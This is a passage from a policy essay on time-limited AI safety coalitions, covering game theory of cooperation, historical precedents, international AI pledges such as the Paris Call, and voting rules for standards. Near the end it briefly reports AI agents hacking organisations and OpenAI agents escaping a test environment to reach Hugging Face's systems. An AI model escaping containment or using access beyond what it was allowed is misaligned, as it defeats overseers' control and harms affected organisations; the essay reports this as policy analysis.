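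This simplifies to p ≥ 1/2. When p = 1/2, both sides of the inequality equal 6 and the game lasts only two rounds on average. Restraint can hold in that game, but it unravels in one that both players know will last a hundred rounds.

The result depends on each developer finding out quickly that the other has raced. If one finds out a round late, the other gets 5 twice, and the required chance of another round rises from 50 to about 71 percent. A coalition that cannot detect cheating promptly therefore needs a higher chance of continuing.

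Real coalitions fall between having a certain end date and ending at random. The Harbour Group, the imaginary coalition, has a term of 24 months and may renew it. If a round takes six months, a term has four rounds. Suppose the members renew with probability q at the end of each term if nobody has cheated, and never renew if somebody has. If the group dissolves, both developers race. Each developer gains 2 more per round when both hold back than when both race, and cheating in the last round of a term also gains 2. The developers will hold back even in that last round if q is at least 1/5. For a term of n rounds, the chance of renewal must be at least 1/(n + 1).

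A fixed-term coalition can therefore still work if its members think that renewal is likely enough and that it depends on how they behave. The 20 percent chance required here is low, but the payoffs are invented, and a developer that could win a whole market by racing once would need a much higher chance of renewal to hold back. Even then, restraint isn't guaranteed, because racing in every round is always an equilibrium too, so the developers still have to trust each other enough to start.

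### Surviving a known end

Cooperation can also survive a known last round in some games. *Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1985) proved that, under weak conditions, a long enough game has equilibria in which the average payoffs come close to any feasible result that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. The main requirement is that a single round has more than one equilibrium, some better for the players than others. The prisoner's dilemma has only one, so players cannot punish cheating by switching to a worse equilibrium in the last round.

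A coalition could add a stage after the last round in which the two developers each decide whether to recognise the other's safety tests, so that neither has to repeat them. Suppose each developer gets 4 if both recognise the tests and 1 if neither does. If only one does, it gets 0 and the other gets 1. Mutual recognition and mutual refusal are both equilibria, because neither developer would gain by changing its choice alone.

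The developers can now agree to recognise each other's tests only if both kept their promises. In the last round before that decision, a developer gets 3 + 4 = 7 from restraint and 5 + 1 = 6 from racing, so restraint is the better choice even though everyone knows when the coalition ends. Cheating earlier is worse still, because the cheater also loses the benefit of restraint in the remaining rounds.

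The threat to refuse recognition is weak because the honest developer would also lose 3 by carrying it out. Once the cheating is over, both developers would gain by overlooking it, and a developer that expects to be forgiven will cheat. Withholding a reward that a government or a customer controls would be a more credible threat, because it need not hurt the developers that kept their word.

People don't behave quite as the theory predicts. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, re-examined earlier experiments and ran a new one. They found that the size of the payoffs and the length of the game significantly affected early cooperation, which would not happen if players reasoned back from the last round. One reason may be that players don't expect their opponents to cheat from the start. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated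 Games* points out that cheating at once is not the best reply to someone who will cooperate until betrayed.

A known end still seems to reduce cooperation. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* describes an experiment by Dal Bó, published in 2005, that compared games with a fixed last round and games of the same expected length with a random end. Players cooperated more when the end was random. But even experienced players often failed to cooperate where, in theory, they could have. These players were all individuals in a laboratory, playing for small sums. A company has lawyers and strategists who can think through the last round, but it also has a reputation that outlasts any one coalition.

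### Short agreements as a threat

The length of an agreement can also affect who joins. Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, examine this in a model of countries that pollute and invest in clean technology. Harstad, in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, gives a version in lecture notes. It works as follows:

1. Countries decide whether to join. The members then agree how much each may emit and for how long the agreement will last. They cannot write investment into the agreement, so each country decides alone how much clean technology to build.
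2. A country with more clean technology can cut emissions more easily, and at the next negotiation the others will ask it to cut more. Shortly before a negotiation, it therefore invests little. Economists call this the hold-up problem.
3. In a long agreement, investment drops only in the final period. In an agreement of one period, the final period is the only one, so members invest no more than they would have without any agreement.
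4. Suppose a country that everyone expected to join stays out. The others can sign a long agreement without it, or sign for one period and wait for it to come back. If they wait, they invest less, and the country that stayed out suffers from the extra pollution along with everyone else.
5. The prospect of this loss can persuade the country to join in the first place. Once all the expected members have joined, they sign a long agreement. The short one remains a threat that nobody has to carry out.

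A large coalition, sometimes including every country, is possible if countries cannot write investment into the agreement. If they can, there is no hold-up problem, and at most three of them join, much as in the older models.

The threat works only if the remaining members prefer waiting to signing a long agreement at once, which they won't if the lost investment would hurt them too much. But if the lost investment hardly matters, the threat deters nobody. The result depends on how expensive clean technology is compared with using less energy. If countries value the next period 90 percent as much as the current one, Harstad's formulas allow a stable coalition of up to 21 countries when this cost ratio is 1, but no more than four when it is 2.

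The members also have to choose the coalition's length themselves, after they know who has joined. If somebody fixes it beforehand, the members can't shorten it if someone stays out, and the coalition shrinks to three members at most. Harstad therefore advises against announcing a length before countries have committed. The Harbour Group did announce one beforehand, when it invited developers to a 24-month coalition.

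In other models, the threat is less effective or short agreements do better. Eichner adds a second clean technology that countries can build quickly. They have no reason to underinvest in it before a negotiation, so if it is cheap enough, the threat disappears and few countries join. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* assumes that members cooperate only partly. In that model, broad, undemanding and short agreements leave every country better off than narrow, demanding and long ones, and membership can grow from a small start.

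The hold-up problem probably applies to companies too. A developer that builds an excellent testing laboratory may face stricter requirements than its rivals in the next version of the standard. That possibility would give it a reason to delay investing until after the renewal. A coalition could reduce the problem by promising not to raise any participant's obligations merely because its testing has improved.

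The threat carries over less well. It works only if an absent developer suffers when the members invest less in safety, but much of that harm would fall on the public. An absent developer might even benefit from an interruption in its rivals' safety work if those rivals later had an accident and lost customers. Developers may also be able to buy testing from outside specialists at short notice, which is like Eichner's quick technology. Battaglini and Harstad also assume that countries keep their promises until the agreement ends. Harstad cites research that finds most states follow most international environmental rules most of the time, but a developer in a voluntary coalition can leave mid-term.

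A coalition that wants to use its term to attract members can invite developers to join before it sets the length of the term, and offer a longer period of stable rules if all the important developers sign.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

One of the best-known pauses in science had no end date. In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter by the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues, asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. Researchers had just learned to join DNA from different organisms, and Berg's group feared that some of the resulting bacteria could spread disease.

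The pause had no end date and was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop such molecules from spreading. The letter also called for an international meeting early the following year, so the signatories knew when they would reconsider the question. By Berg's later account, scientists everywhere observed the pause.

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. The participants decided that most of the work should resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment, and that scientists should still not attempt the most dangerous ones. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines for the research it funded. A laboratory that broke them could lose its NIH funding. The NIH later relaxed the guidelines considerably, as experience suggested that the dangers were smaller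 than feared.

This is close to what supporters of temporary coalitions hope for. A voluntary pause of about seven months gave people time to write rules, a public body took them over, and they changed with the evidence. But the moratorium was an agreement among scientists, and companies and civil society organisations had little part in it. Most of the researchers depended on public funds, so the funder could enforce what they had agreed. The guidelines did not bind private companies that worked without NIH money. A frontier AI developer pays for its research with its investors' money, and it could lose customers as well as publications in a seven-month delay.

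### The ACT-Accelerator

The Access to COVID-19 Tools Accelerator, or ACT-Accelerator, was closer to a time-limited multistakeholder coalition. The World Health Organization, the European Commission, France and the Gates Foundation launched it with other partners in April 2020 to speed up the development and fair distribution of tests, treatments and vaccines. Governments, health agencies, foundations, drug companies and civil society organisations took part. It dealt with one emergency and could not compel anybody to act. But its job was to raise money and supply goods, and it did not ask its members to follow a safety standard.

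The ACT-Accelerator aimed to provide 500 million tests and 245 million courses of treatment to poorer countries by the middle of 2021. COVAX, its vaccine branch, planned to deliver two billion doses by the end of that year but passed one billion only in January 2022. Rich governments, including some that gave money to COVAX, had bought much of the early supply directly from manufacturers, and India restricted exports from one of COVAX's main suppliers. The ACT-Accelerator could not stop either. It also asked for $23.4 billion for the year to September 2022 and received much less.

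The partners extended the work beyond its first phase and began winding it down in October 2022. COVAX closed at the end of 2023, after delivering nearly two billion doses. Gavi, which helped run COVAX, added COVID-19 vaccination to its regular programmes.

The ACT-Accelerator's limited lifespan does not seem to have caused its main failures. A permanent body without authority would also have struggled to get doses that richer governments had already bought. The limited lifespan did make the ACT-Accelerator easier to close. It consisted largely of organisations that existed before it and would continue after it, so they could take over the remaining work.

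### A report with a one-year mandate

The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI is the clearest case of a short mandate in AI. Britain, 28 countries and the European Union launched it at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. It collects evidence and sets no standard, so participants don't have to accept limits on what they do. Advisers from companies, universities and civil society contributed, but Bengio had the final say over the text.

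*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) describes the one-year first mandate of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI as an implicit admission that later editions might need to look different. The report also had a simple procedure, which the British government set up on its own. An interim report appeared in May 2024, about six months after the launch. The UN's climate panel typically takes five to seven years to produce a report, and its summaries need line-by-line approval from 195 governments.

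Because the work was done quickly, only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich, and the report covered risks but not benefits. As the mandate ran out, it wasn't clear who should continue the work. Pouget and colleagues considered the OECD, the International Science Council and the network of government AI safety institutes, and found drawbacks in all three. They recommended that the British-led process continue until another was ready, because a new one would need time to win support, hire staff and agree on its methods.

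That is roughly what happened. The first full report came out in January 2025, and Bengio's team published updates that autumn and a second full report in February 2026. The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel in August 2025. The work continued after the first mandate ended, but the end date did not force governments to find the permanent home that Pouget and colleagues wanted for the report. Members also give up much less by continuing a scientific review than by renewing a promise to delay a product.

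### Commitments that end when regulation begins

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and other matters. The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

A clause that ends voluntary commitments once regulation takes effect is sensible in principle. It avoids a gap between the commitments and the law, and it spares companies from following two sets of rules. A company that expects strict regulation may also sign more readily if it knows the voluntary rules will then end.

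Nobody is responsible for deciding when regulation has ended the commitments. The European Union's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and a California law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026. Both cover some of the same issues as the commitments. The clause does not specify whether a foreign or state law is enough, or whether a law on testing ends a promise about something else. A company could therefore argue that its commitments have lapsed while a critic argues that they have years to run. If federal regulation never comes, the commitments have no end date.

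### Terms and the pace of AI progress

Whether a year is a long time depends on how fast the technology changes. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that models complete with a 50 percent success rate. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* estimated in January 2026 that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of a little over four months, using an 80 percent success rate. The table uses a doubling time of four months.

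| Period | Length | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium until Asilomar | 7 months | About 3 times |
| First mandate of the scientific report | 12 months | 8 times |
| Term of the Harbour Group | 24 months | 64 times |
| ISO's default limit for a new standard | 36 months | 512 times |

These figures are rough. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, which leading models had reached by the spring of 2026. Also, a model that can work on a task for eight times as long is not eight times as dangerous. But the figures show why a test from the first month of a two-year term may be useless by the last month.

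The Harbour Group needs enough time to agree on a test, but if it adopts one in month 20, only four months remain to use it. A longer term would help the group but make the problem of outdated tests worse. The group could avoid this by setting a shorter term for each version of the test than for the coalition. For example, the members might commit to three years of cooperation and let each version expire after six or nine months. They would then update the test regularly without deciding each time whether to stay together.

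A slowdown would ease the same conflict from the other side. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing AI development to gain a year or two. Anthropic could commit on its own to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, another of his proposals, but slowing the industry requires its rivals to slow down too, and antitrust law may limit what the companies can agree to.

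If developers stopped completely for a year, they would delay their work by a year. At half speed, the same delay would take two years, and a two-year delay would take four. A two-year coalition that slowed its members by half would therefore gain only one year, the lower end of what Amodei asked for.

A slowdown with a known end date also invites the unravelling described above. Developers could spend the final months buying chips and preparing large training runs, then start them all when the term ends. Some of the time gained would then be lost. The coalition would do better to relax its limits in stages, each conditional on developers having met a safety requirement.

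### Ways to end a coalition

A fixed date is the simplest choice. Everyone can plan for it, and there is no room to dispute whether it has arrived. But members also know exactly when they will no longer have anything to lose, and whoever chooses the date has to guess how long the work will take. Starting the term when the standard is adopted, with a separate deadline for adoption, would at least keep slow negotiations from using up the whole term.

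A coalition that ends when a specified event occurs lasts as long as the problem does. The 1974 moratorium worked this way, and so do the White House commitments, but only Berg and his colleagues called for a meeting to examine the evidence. A coalition that ends when "adequate regulation" exists should name someone to decide whether it does, and set a latest end date in case the event never comes. An event that members can bring about themselves is risky. If a pause ends as soon as one developer passes a certain capability, each developer has a reason to pass it first.

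A renewal vote makes the future uncertain in the way the repeated game requires, provided members see a real chance of continuing. Under a simple majority rule, the four governments and three civil society organisations among the Harbour Group's thirteen members could renew the group against the wishes of all six developers, who would then leave. A unanimity rule would let one developer end the coalition. Requiring a majority within each of the three kinds of member would avoid both results, though three developers voting together could still block a renewal. The members could also agree to keep the current test in force for a few months after a failed vote, so that a developer cannot use the deadline alone to get a weaker test.

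Renewal can work when members have seen results. Brands and unions signed the Bangladesh Accord, a five-year agreement on factory safety, in 2013 and later replaced it with successor agreements. The Accord was legally binding, however, so it may be a weaker precedent for voluntary coalitions.

Finally, a coalition can hand its standard to a permanent body, as the scientists at Asilomar in effect did with the NIH. This suits a standard that has proved useful and needs regular maintenance more than renegotiation. The new body may be slower and have different members. A regulator can also enforce what the coalition could only request, so developers that don't want enforcement may resist a good standard from the start. The Harbour Group would have to approach its successor long before month 24, because the new body would need to agree on how to change the test and hire people who understand it.

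## Who has joined AI coalitions and who has not

Governments and companies have signed many AI safety pledges since 2023. The table lists seven of the best known, none of which has a known end date.

| Arrangement | Date | Governments | Companies | Civil society | Stated term | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 and the EU | Attended, did not sign | Attended, did not sign | None | Russia |
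| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | Britain and South Korea organised them | 16, later 20 | None | None, but a deadline for publishing frameworks | DeepSeek, Alibaba |
| Chinese industry alliance's commitments | December 2024 | None | 17 at first, all Chinese | None | None | All developers outside China |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | 58, the EU and the African Union Commission | None | None | None | United States, Britain |
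| EU code of practice | July 2025 | The European Commission oversees it | 26 at first, plus xAI for one chapter | None | None | Meta, Chinese developers |
| White House Accord | September 2026 | United States | 6 | None | None reported | All other governments, Microsoft, Amazon |
| Paris Call | November 2026 | 6 on Canada's list | 10 | 4 | None | United States, China, Google, Meta |

### Bletchley, Seoul and the Chinese commitments

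The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit. The Logic's *Countries pledge more AI governance cooperation* describes company executives and civil society representatives in the audience, but only governments signed. The signatories accepted that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm and promised to study the risks together, which a government could do without testing any models. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, acknowledged at the summit that nobody agreed on how, when or even whether those risks would materialise.

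On the second day, a smaller group that did not include China went further and backed a plan for governments to help test new models before and after release. The group consisted of ten governments, the EU and several leading developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta.

RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* says that one purpose of these summits was to give companies a place to present and improve their safety frameworks. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks, though not all of them met the deadline. All 16 also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below a certain threshold. Each company sets that threshold itself, which makes the promise much easier to sign.

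Zhipu AI was the only company from mainland China among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. Seven months later, 17 Chinese companies, including Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, signed a separate set of commitments from China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, look for weaknesses in their models and share more information about those models, much as Western companies had. A company missing from an international list may therefore have made similar promises at home. But a domestic pledge gives foreign rivals little reassurance if they had no part in writing it and cannot easily check it.

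### The refusals of February 2025

France and India co-chaired the next summit, in Paris. Canada's Prime Minister's Office (2025) lists 60 signatories to the final statement, including China. The United States and Britain refused to sign.

The statement covered far more than safety. The version that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published deals at length with AI's energy use and with building AI in the public interest. On safety, the signatories praised the two earlier summits but only "noted" the voluntary commitments made there, according to the text in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit*.

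The two governments that refused to sign seem to have wanted opposite things. Reuters reported that the United States gave no immediate reason, but Vice President J.D. Vance warned in his summit speech that excessive regulation could kill a booming industry (Europe 1, *Sommet de Paris*). Britain complained that the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and avoided the harder questions about national security. A stricter text might have won over Britain, but it would hardly have attracted the United States. ICT4Peace's *The Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) suggests that Britain's real motive may have been to stay close to Washington, in which case redrafting the statement would not have helped.

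Six of the 28 countries that had signed at Bletchley, including Israel, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, did not sign in Paris, even though the statement required very little of them.

### A law in Europe and a president in Washington

The EU code of practice is voluntary, but developers of general-purpose models have duties under the AI Act whether or not they sign, and following the code is a convenient way to show that they meet them. Earlier research on voluntary programmes identified this kind of gentler treatment by regulators as a reason to join. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, so it has to demonstrate compliance in some other way. Because the Act gave developers a reason to sign, the good turnout is weak evidence that they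 would sign an equally detailed text without such a law.

Meta signed the White House Accord with President Trump, as did Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to NDTV Profit's report of September 2026. The Accord asks for internal controls and outside auditors but is not legally enforceable. With one government and no civil society organisations, it is closer to a bargain between an industry and its home government than to a multistakeholder coalition.

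OpenAI and Anthropic have signed all four of the arrangements in the table that were open to American developers. Google has signed three and Meta two. It is encouraging that OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies with the most capable models, but a company that signs every text may have concluded that signing places little burden on it.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, after talks between political leaders and AI executives at the G7 summit in Évian in June, French president Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 participants, some in Paris and others by video. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI safety and security, the only arrangement in the table with signatories from governments, companies and civil society.

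The list in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) is as follows:

- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.
- **Civil society:** LawZero, a research organisation that Yoshua Bengio founded; SaferAI, which rates how well companies manage risk; AI Safety Connect, which organises meetings on the subject; and Ifri, a French institute of international relations.

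Government.nl published a different list the next morning. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, leaves out Sakana AI and includes no civil society organisations. Canada had warned that its list was still changing, and leaders of the three extra countries attended the meeting, so those countries may have signed later, but that would not explain why Sakana AI is missing.

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes verification among the areas where the participants want immediate results, but the slightly different Canadian version omits it.

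The first of the signatories' three commitments concerns testing. Policymakers, researchers and developers will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, particularly cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a public repository, using a standard format that would let outsiders compare one company's results with another's. But the text does not define "non-sensitive", so a developer could presumably withhold the findings that matter most.

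The second commitment assigns responsibilities to each kind of actor. Developers must disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also agree to support testing by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A developer that now gives outsiders a few days with a finished model could argue that it already complies.

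The promise about shutdown is firmer. Developers commit to mechanisms that can stop their models, including during training and internal use, when the public may not know that a model exists. This promise is closer to a safety standard than anything else in the Call because an outsider with access could check whether the mechanism is there. But it has two large gaps: the text does not specify when a developer has to use the mechanism, and it covers only operations within the developer's control. Once a company releases a model's weights, as Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs do for some of their models, other people can run copies on their own computers that the company cannot switch off. The signatories acknowledge the related danger that users will remove a model's safeguards, but they make no specific promise about it.

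Another clause, which may matter more, commits the signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities establish or recognise. It requires nothing where no such standard exists. But if the French government recognised the Harbour Group's cyberattack test, for instance, Anthropic and OpenAI would already have promised to follow it. The Call could therefore commit signatories to standards that others write later, although a company might dispute which national authorities count as competent.

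The third commitment covers warnings. The signatories support rapid alert systems and sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and losses of control. The language is weaker here, as they "recognize the value" of better reporting and of exploring whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. They do not say how soon a developer must report an incident, who should receive the report or what makes an incident serious. Governments do commit to confidential channels through which employees can raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

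The Call has no timetable, term or sanctions. It also sets no date for the next meeting, although even the scientists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 had done so. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the Call lacks enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to anything in the text, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

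### Attending and signing

Macron said afterwards that he had secured commitments "from everyone", according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), but this is true only of those who signed. The US Treasury secretary and representatives of the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, also attended (ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026)), but none of the three institutions is on either list of signatories. Some early reports referred to seven companies because executives from seven took part in the meeting, but ten companies signed.

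BetaKit reported that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed the Call. No Chinese company is on either list. Measured against the four degrees of success, the Call has an agreed text but lacks several important actors.

The American government's absence also weakens the signatures of American companies. *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (The National, 2026) reported that in June 2026 President Trump ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, and that the company cut off access for all users. Although the order was unrelated to the Paris Call, it shows that a developer's home government can override its plans within days. The American government could likewise forbid a company from sharing test results that it had sincerely promised to France.

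Disagreement about what needs doing may not be the main reason for China's absence. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh for the China-based World Internet Conference, calls for comparable safety evaluations, checks on whether companies keep their commitments, and joint reporting of incidents. This agenda is close to that of the Paris Call. Contributors came from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, as well as SaferAI and AI Safety Connect. The report does not represent any company's or country's position, and agreeing on an agenda is much easier than accepting foreign evaluators.

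The four civil society signatures on the finished text don't show that those organisations took part in the decisions behind it. The commitments mostly address policymakers, researchers and developers, so a civil society organisation that signs takes on few duties. Its main contribution may be to tell the public when other signatories break their commitments.

### The network of government institutes

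The signatories of the Paris Call want to build on an existing network of government bodies that test AI. After Bletchley, Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, and others followed. The *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* described the two governments' cooperation as part of a growing network. The network became a formal group in 2024, without China. Its ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

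The group began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In late 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "Safety" from its name as the British and American institutes had done earlier that year. The new name fairly describes the work members can agree on, which is comparing testing methods, running joint tests and publishing research. Australia and Canada, for example, have led joint work on the risks of AI-generated content, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The network cannot set binding limits on developers or stop a release.

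Membership in the network doesn't require much, either. Australia was a founding member but didn't plan to establish its own institute until the first half of 2026. The advantage of this low threshold is that governments that reject a political declaration may still be willing to let their engineers compare tests. The United States, for example, helped to found the network but signed neither the Paris statement of 2025 nor the Paris Call. A coalition that needs American expertise could get some of it this way. Governments would still have to decide how much danger to accept, even if their engineers agreed on how to measure it.

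### Does wider membership mean weaker content?

Nordhaus and other economists expect voluntary coalitions to be either small or undemanding. The Bletchley summit offers the clearest comparison, because a larger and a smaller group met there in the same week, with the same host, to discuss the same technology. The larger group, which included China, agreed to study the risks, while the smaller one agreed on a plan for testing models.

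Macron's two texts fit the same pattern. The 2025 statement had 60 signatories and barely mentioned safety, while the Paris Call has about 20 and includes a promise about shutdown. But the Paris Call came 21 months later. By late 2026, BetaKit points out, AI agents had tried to hack businesses and governments, sometimes successfully. Those incidents might have led to a stronger text even with 60 signatories.

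Twice as many companies eventually signed the Seoul commitments as signed the Paris Call, and they came from more parts of the world, yet the Seoul commitments include a promise to hold back dangerous models that the Paris Call lacks. The EU code has even more signatories and is far more detailed, though the AI Act backs it. The White House Accord has only seven signatories but is no more enforceable than the rest.

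Counting signatories can also mislead because they give up different things. A developer that endorses testing might lose sales, but a government won't. Adding thirty governments to a text about developers' duties may therefore change its content less than adding one reluctant developer.

Seven cases would be too few to settle the question even if they were a random sample. Their rankings by size and by strictness would need a correlation of about 0.79 to pass the usual statistical test, on a scale where 0 means the rankings are unrelated and 1 means they match perfectly. The cases are also far from random, because they are well-known arrangements that were successfully concluded, which leaves out failed negotiations, and many of the same companies and governments appear in several of them.

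It is also unclear whether large groups weaken a text or join because it is already weak. Organisers often choose the guests and the level of ambition together. Macron could have invited 60 governments to sign the Paris Call, but it would take a record of the drafts to show what they would have removed. The cases are compatible with a trade-off between size and strictness, but they also suggest that a coalition can avoid it when a law backs the text or when each member sets its own limits.

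### Small groups and exposed countries

An agreement among the few companies that develop the most capable models could cover most of the immediate danger. A small group can also work quickly. Less than five months passed between the Évian meeting and the Paris Call. Its members may also have something to trade. At Évian, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke of "complementary strengths", with American companies having the best models and Europe offering innovators and a large market for industrial AI.

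Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a more ambitious proposal in an essay the same month, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wants governments to have the power to block dangerous models after independent testing. Internationally, a coalition of democracies would coordinate these rules, share advanced chips with trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access to them. He hopes every country will eventually join.

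Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that the dangers Amodei describes, such as biological weapons, threaten people whether or not their governments belong to the coalition. He adds that a coalition cannot verify what happens in countries it excludes, and that those countries have little reason to obey rules they did not help write. Ryan is particularly concerned about developing countries, which appear in Amodei's essay only as possible recipients of benefits. Many of these countries have hospitals that could not cope with a sudden epidemic, weak defences against cyberattacks and economies that depend on a few digital platforms. He wants the most exposed countries to have a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting, and a body with wider legitimacy than any single coalition to certify the most dangerous systems.

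The argument about legitimacy seems stronger than the one about verification. Inviting China into a coalition does not mean that Chinese developers would admit inspectors, and Wilkinson and colleagues think that China could not accept inspections that exposed its models' weights. Ryan himself notes that talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft after years of work. He takes this as a reason to start designing verification early, but it also shows that a broad forum can work on a text for years without reaching agreement.

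His main example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which includes rivals as well as friends, though the United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of it before other countries joined. Its initial term was 25 years, after which members had to decide whether to extend it, and in 1995 they made it permanent. The treaty is legally binding on states and gives companies and civil society organisations no vote, so it is only loosely comparable to a voluntary AI coalition. Still, it suggests that a small group can write a first text that many countries later accept, at least if the group includes the main rivals. The Paris Call does not meet that condition, because neither the American nor the Chinese government has joined.

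Wider membership also brings in governments that cannot yet do what they promise. In Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's report on how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier AI risks, fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses. The warnings in the Paris Call would depend on such arrangements. A coalition could admit countries that lack them and help those countries set them up, but it would need money and staff that the Call does not provide.

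The Call remains open to new signatories. Libnanews reports that Britain intends to make AI a priority when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, has stressed that countries may take different approaches to monitoring models. Allowing for those differences would make it easier for more governments to join but harder to agree on a single test. Countries that join later will do so after others have chosen the priorities. Sierra Leone is the only African signatory on the Dutch list.

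## How members agree on a standard

Mueller and Yoo (2025) point out in *Taking Standards Seriously* that every standards body has its own rules on who takes part, who sets the agenda and how members vote, and that these rules can strongly influence the finished text. A coalition without legal power has an extra reason to care about procedure, because a developer that considers the process unfair can leave.

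### From scope to revision

Suppose the Harbour Group, the imaginary coalition of four governments, six developers and three civil society organisations, starts work on its cyberattack test by deciding the scope. The developers would prefer a rule that covers only models they release to customers, because it would not apply to their internal work. That would leave a serious gap. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* lists several incidents from 2026, all of which happened before the systems reached customers. In one, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Even a perfect test just before release would have come too late to prevent these incidents.

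The group then needs people to write the text. A large developer can lend it three engineers for a year, while a civil society organisation may struggle to spare one person. Mueller and Yoo concede that the people with the deepest technical knowledge often have interests that differ from the public's, and that those best placed to represent the public tend to lack that knowledge. The group could appoint independent drafters or pay for experts to work for the civil society members, but either way whoever picks the drafters gains influence.

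Whoever writes the first draft has a lot of influence, because everyone else has to argue for changes to it. The draft can also contain commitments that are weaker than they look. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion piece, observes that the White House Accord of September 2026 uses "should" throughout its 308 words. A developer that "should" give testers access can still refuse in a particular case. "Where appropriate" has much the same effect, and a negotiator can ask for it late, when nobody wants to reopen the text.

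The comment stage favours members with large legal departments, which can answer a long draft in two weeks. Private meetings with the drafters are more useful than written comments because the two sides can bargain in them. The Harbour Group could reduce this advantage by publishing all comments, notes of any private meetings, and the drafters' reasons for accepting or rejecting each proposal.

A numerical example shows how much the decision rule matters. Suppose the members disagree about how many working days a tester should get with each model. The six developers want 2, 5, 5, 10, 15 and 20 days, the four governments want 20, 20, 30 and 30, and the three civil society organisations want 30, 40 and 60. Each member would accept up to twice its preferred number rather than have no test. They vote yes or no on a single draft, and if it fails there is no test.

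| Decision rule | Longest test that can pass | Developers that would rather have no test |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 4 days | None |
| Majority within each kind of member | 10 days | 1 |
| Simple majority of all 13 | 40 days | 5 |

Under a simple majority, the drafter has great power. A 40-day draft would pass by eight votes to five, and so would a 5-day draft, by twelve to one, because even the strictest members prefer a short test to none. If members could propose amendments, the result would move towards 20 days, the middle of the thirteen preferences. But members who lose a vote can leave, and five of the six developers would rather have no test than a 40-day one. Formal standards bodies usually seek consensus, meaning that nobody maintains a serious objection. This is less strict than unanimity, but it gives the chair considerable say over which objections are serious.

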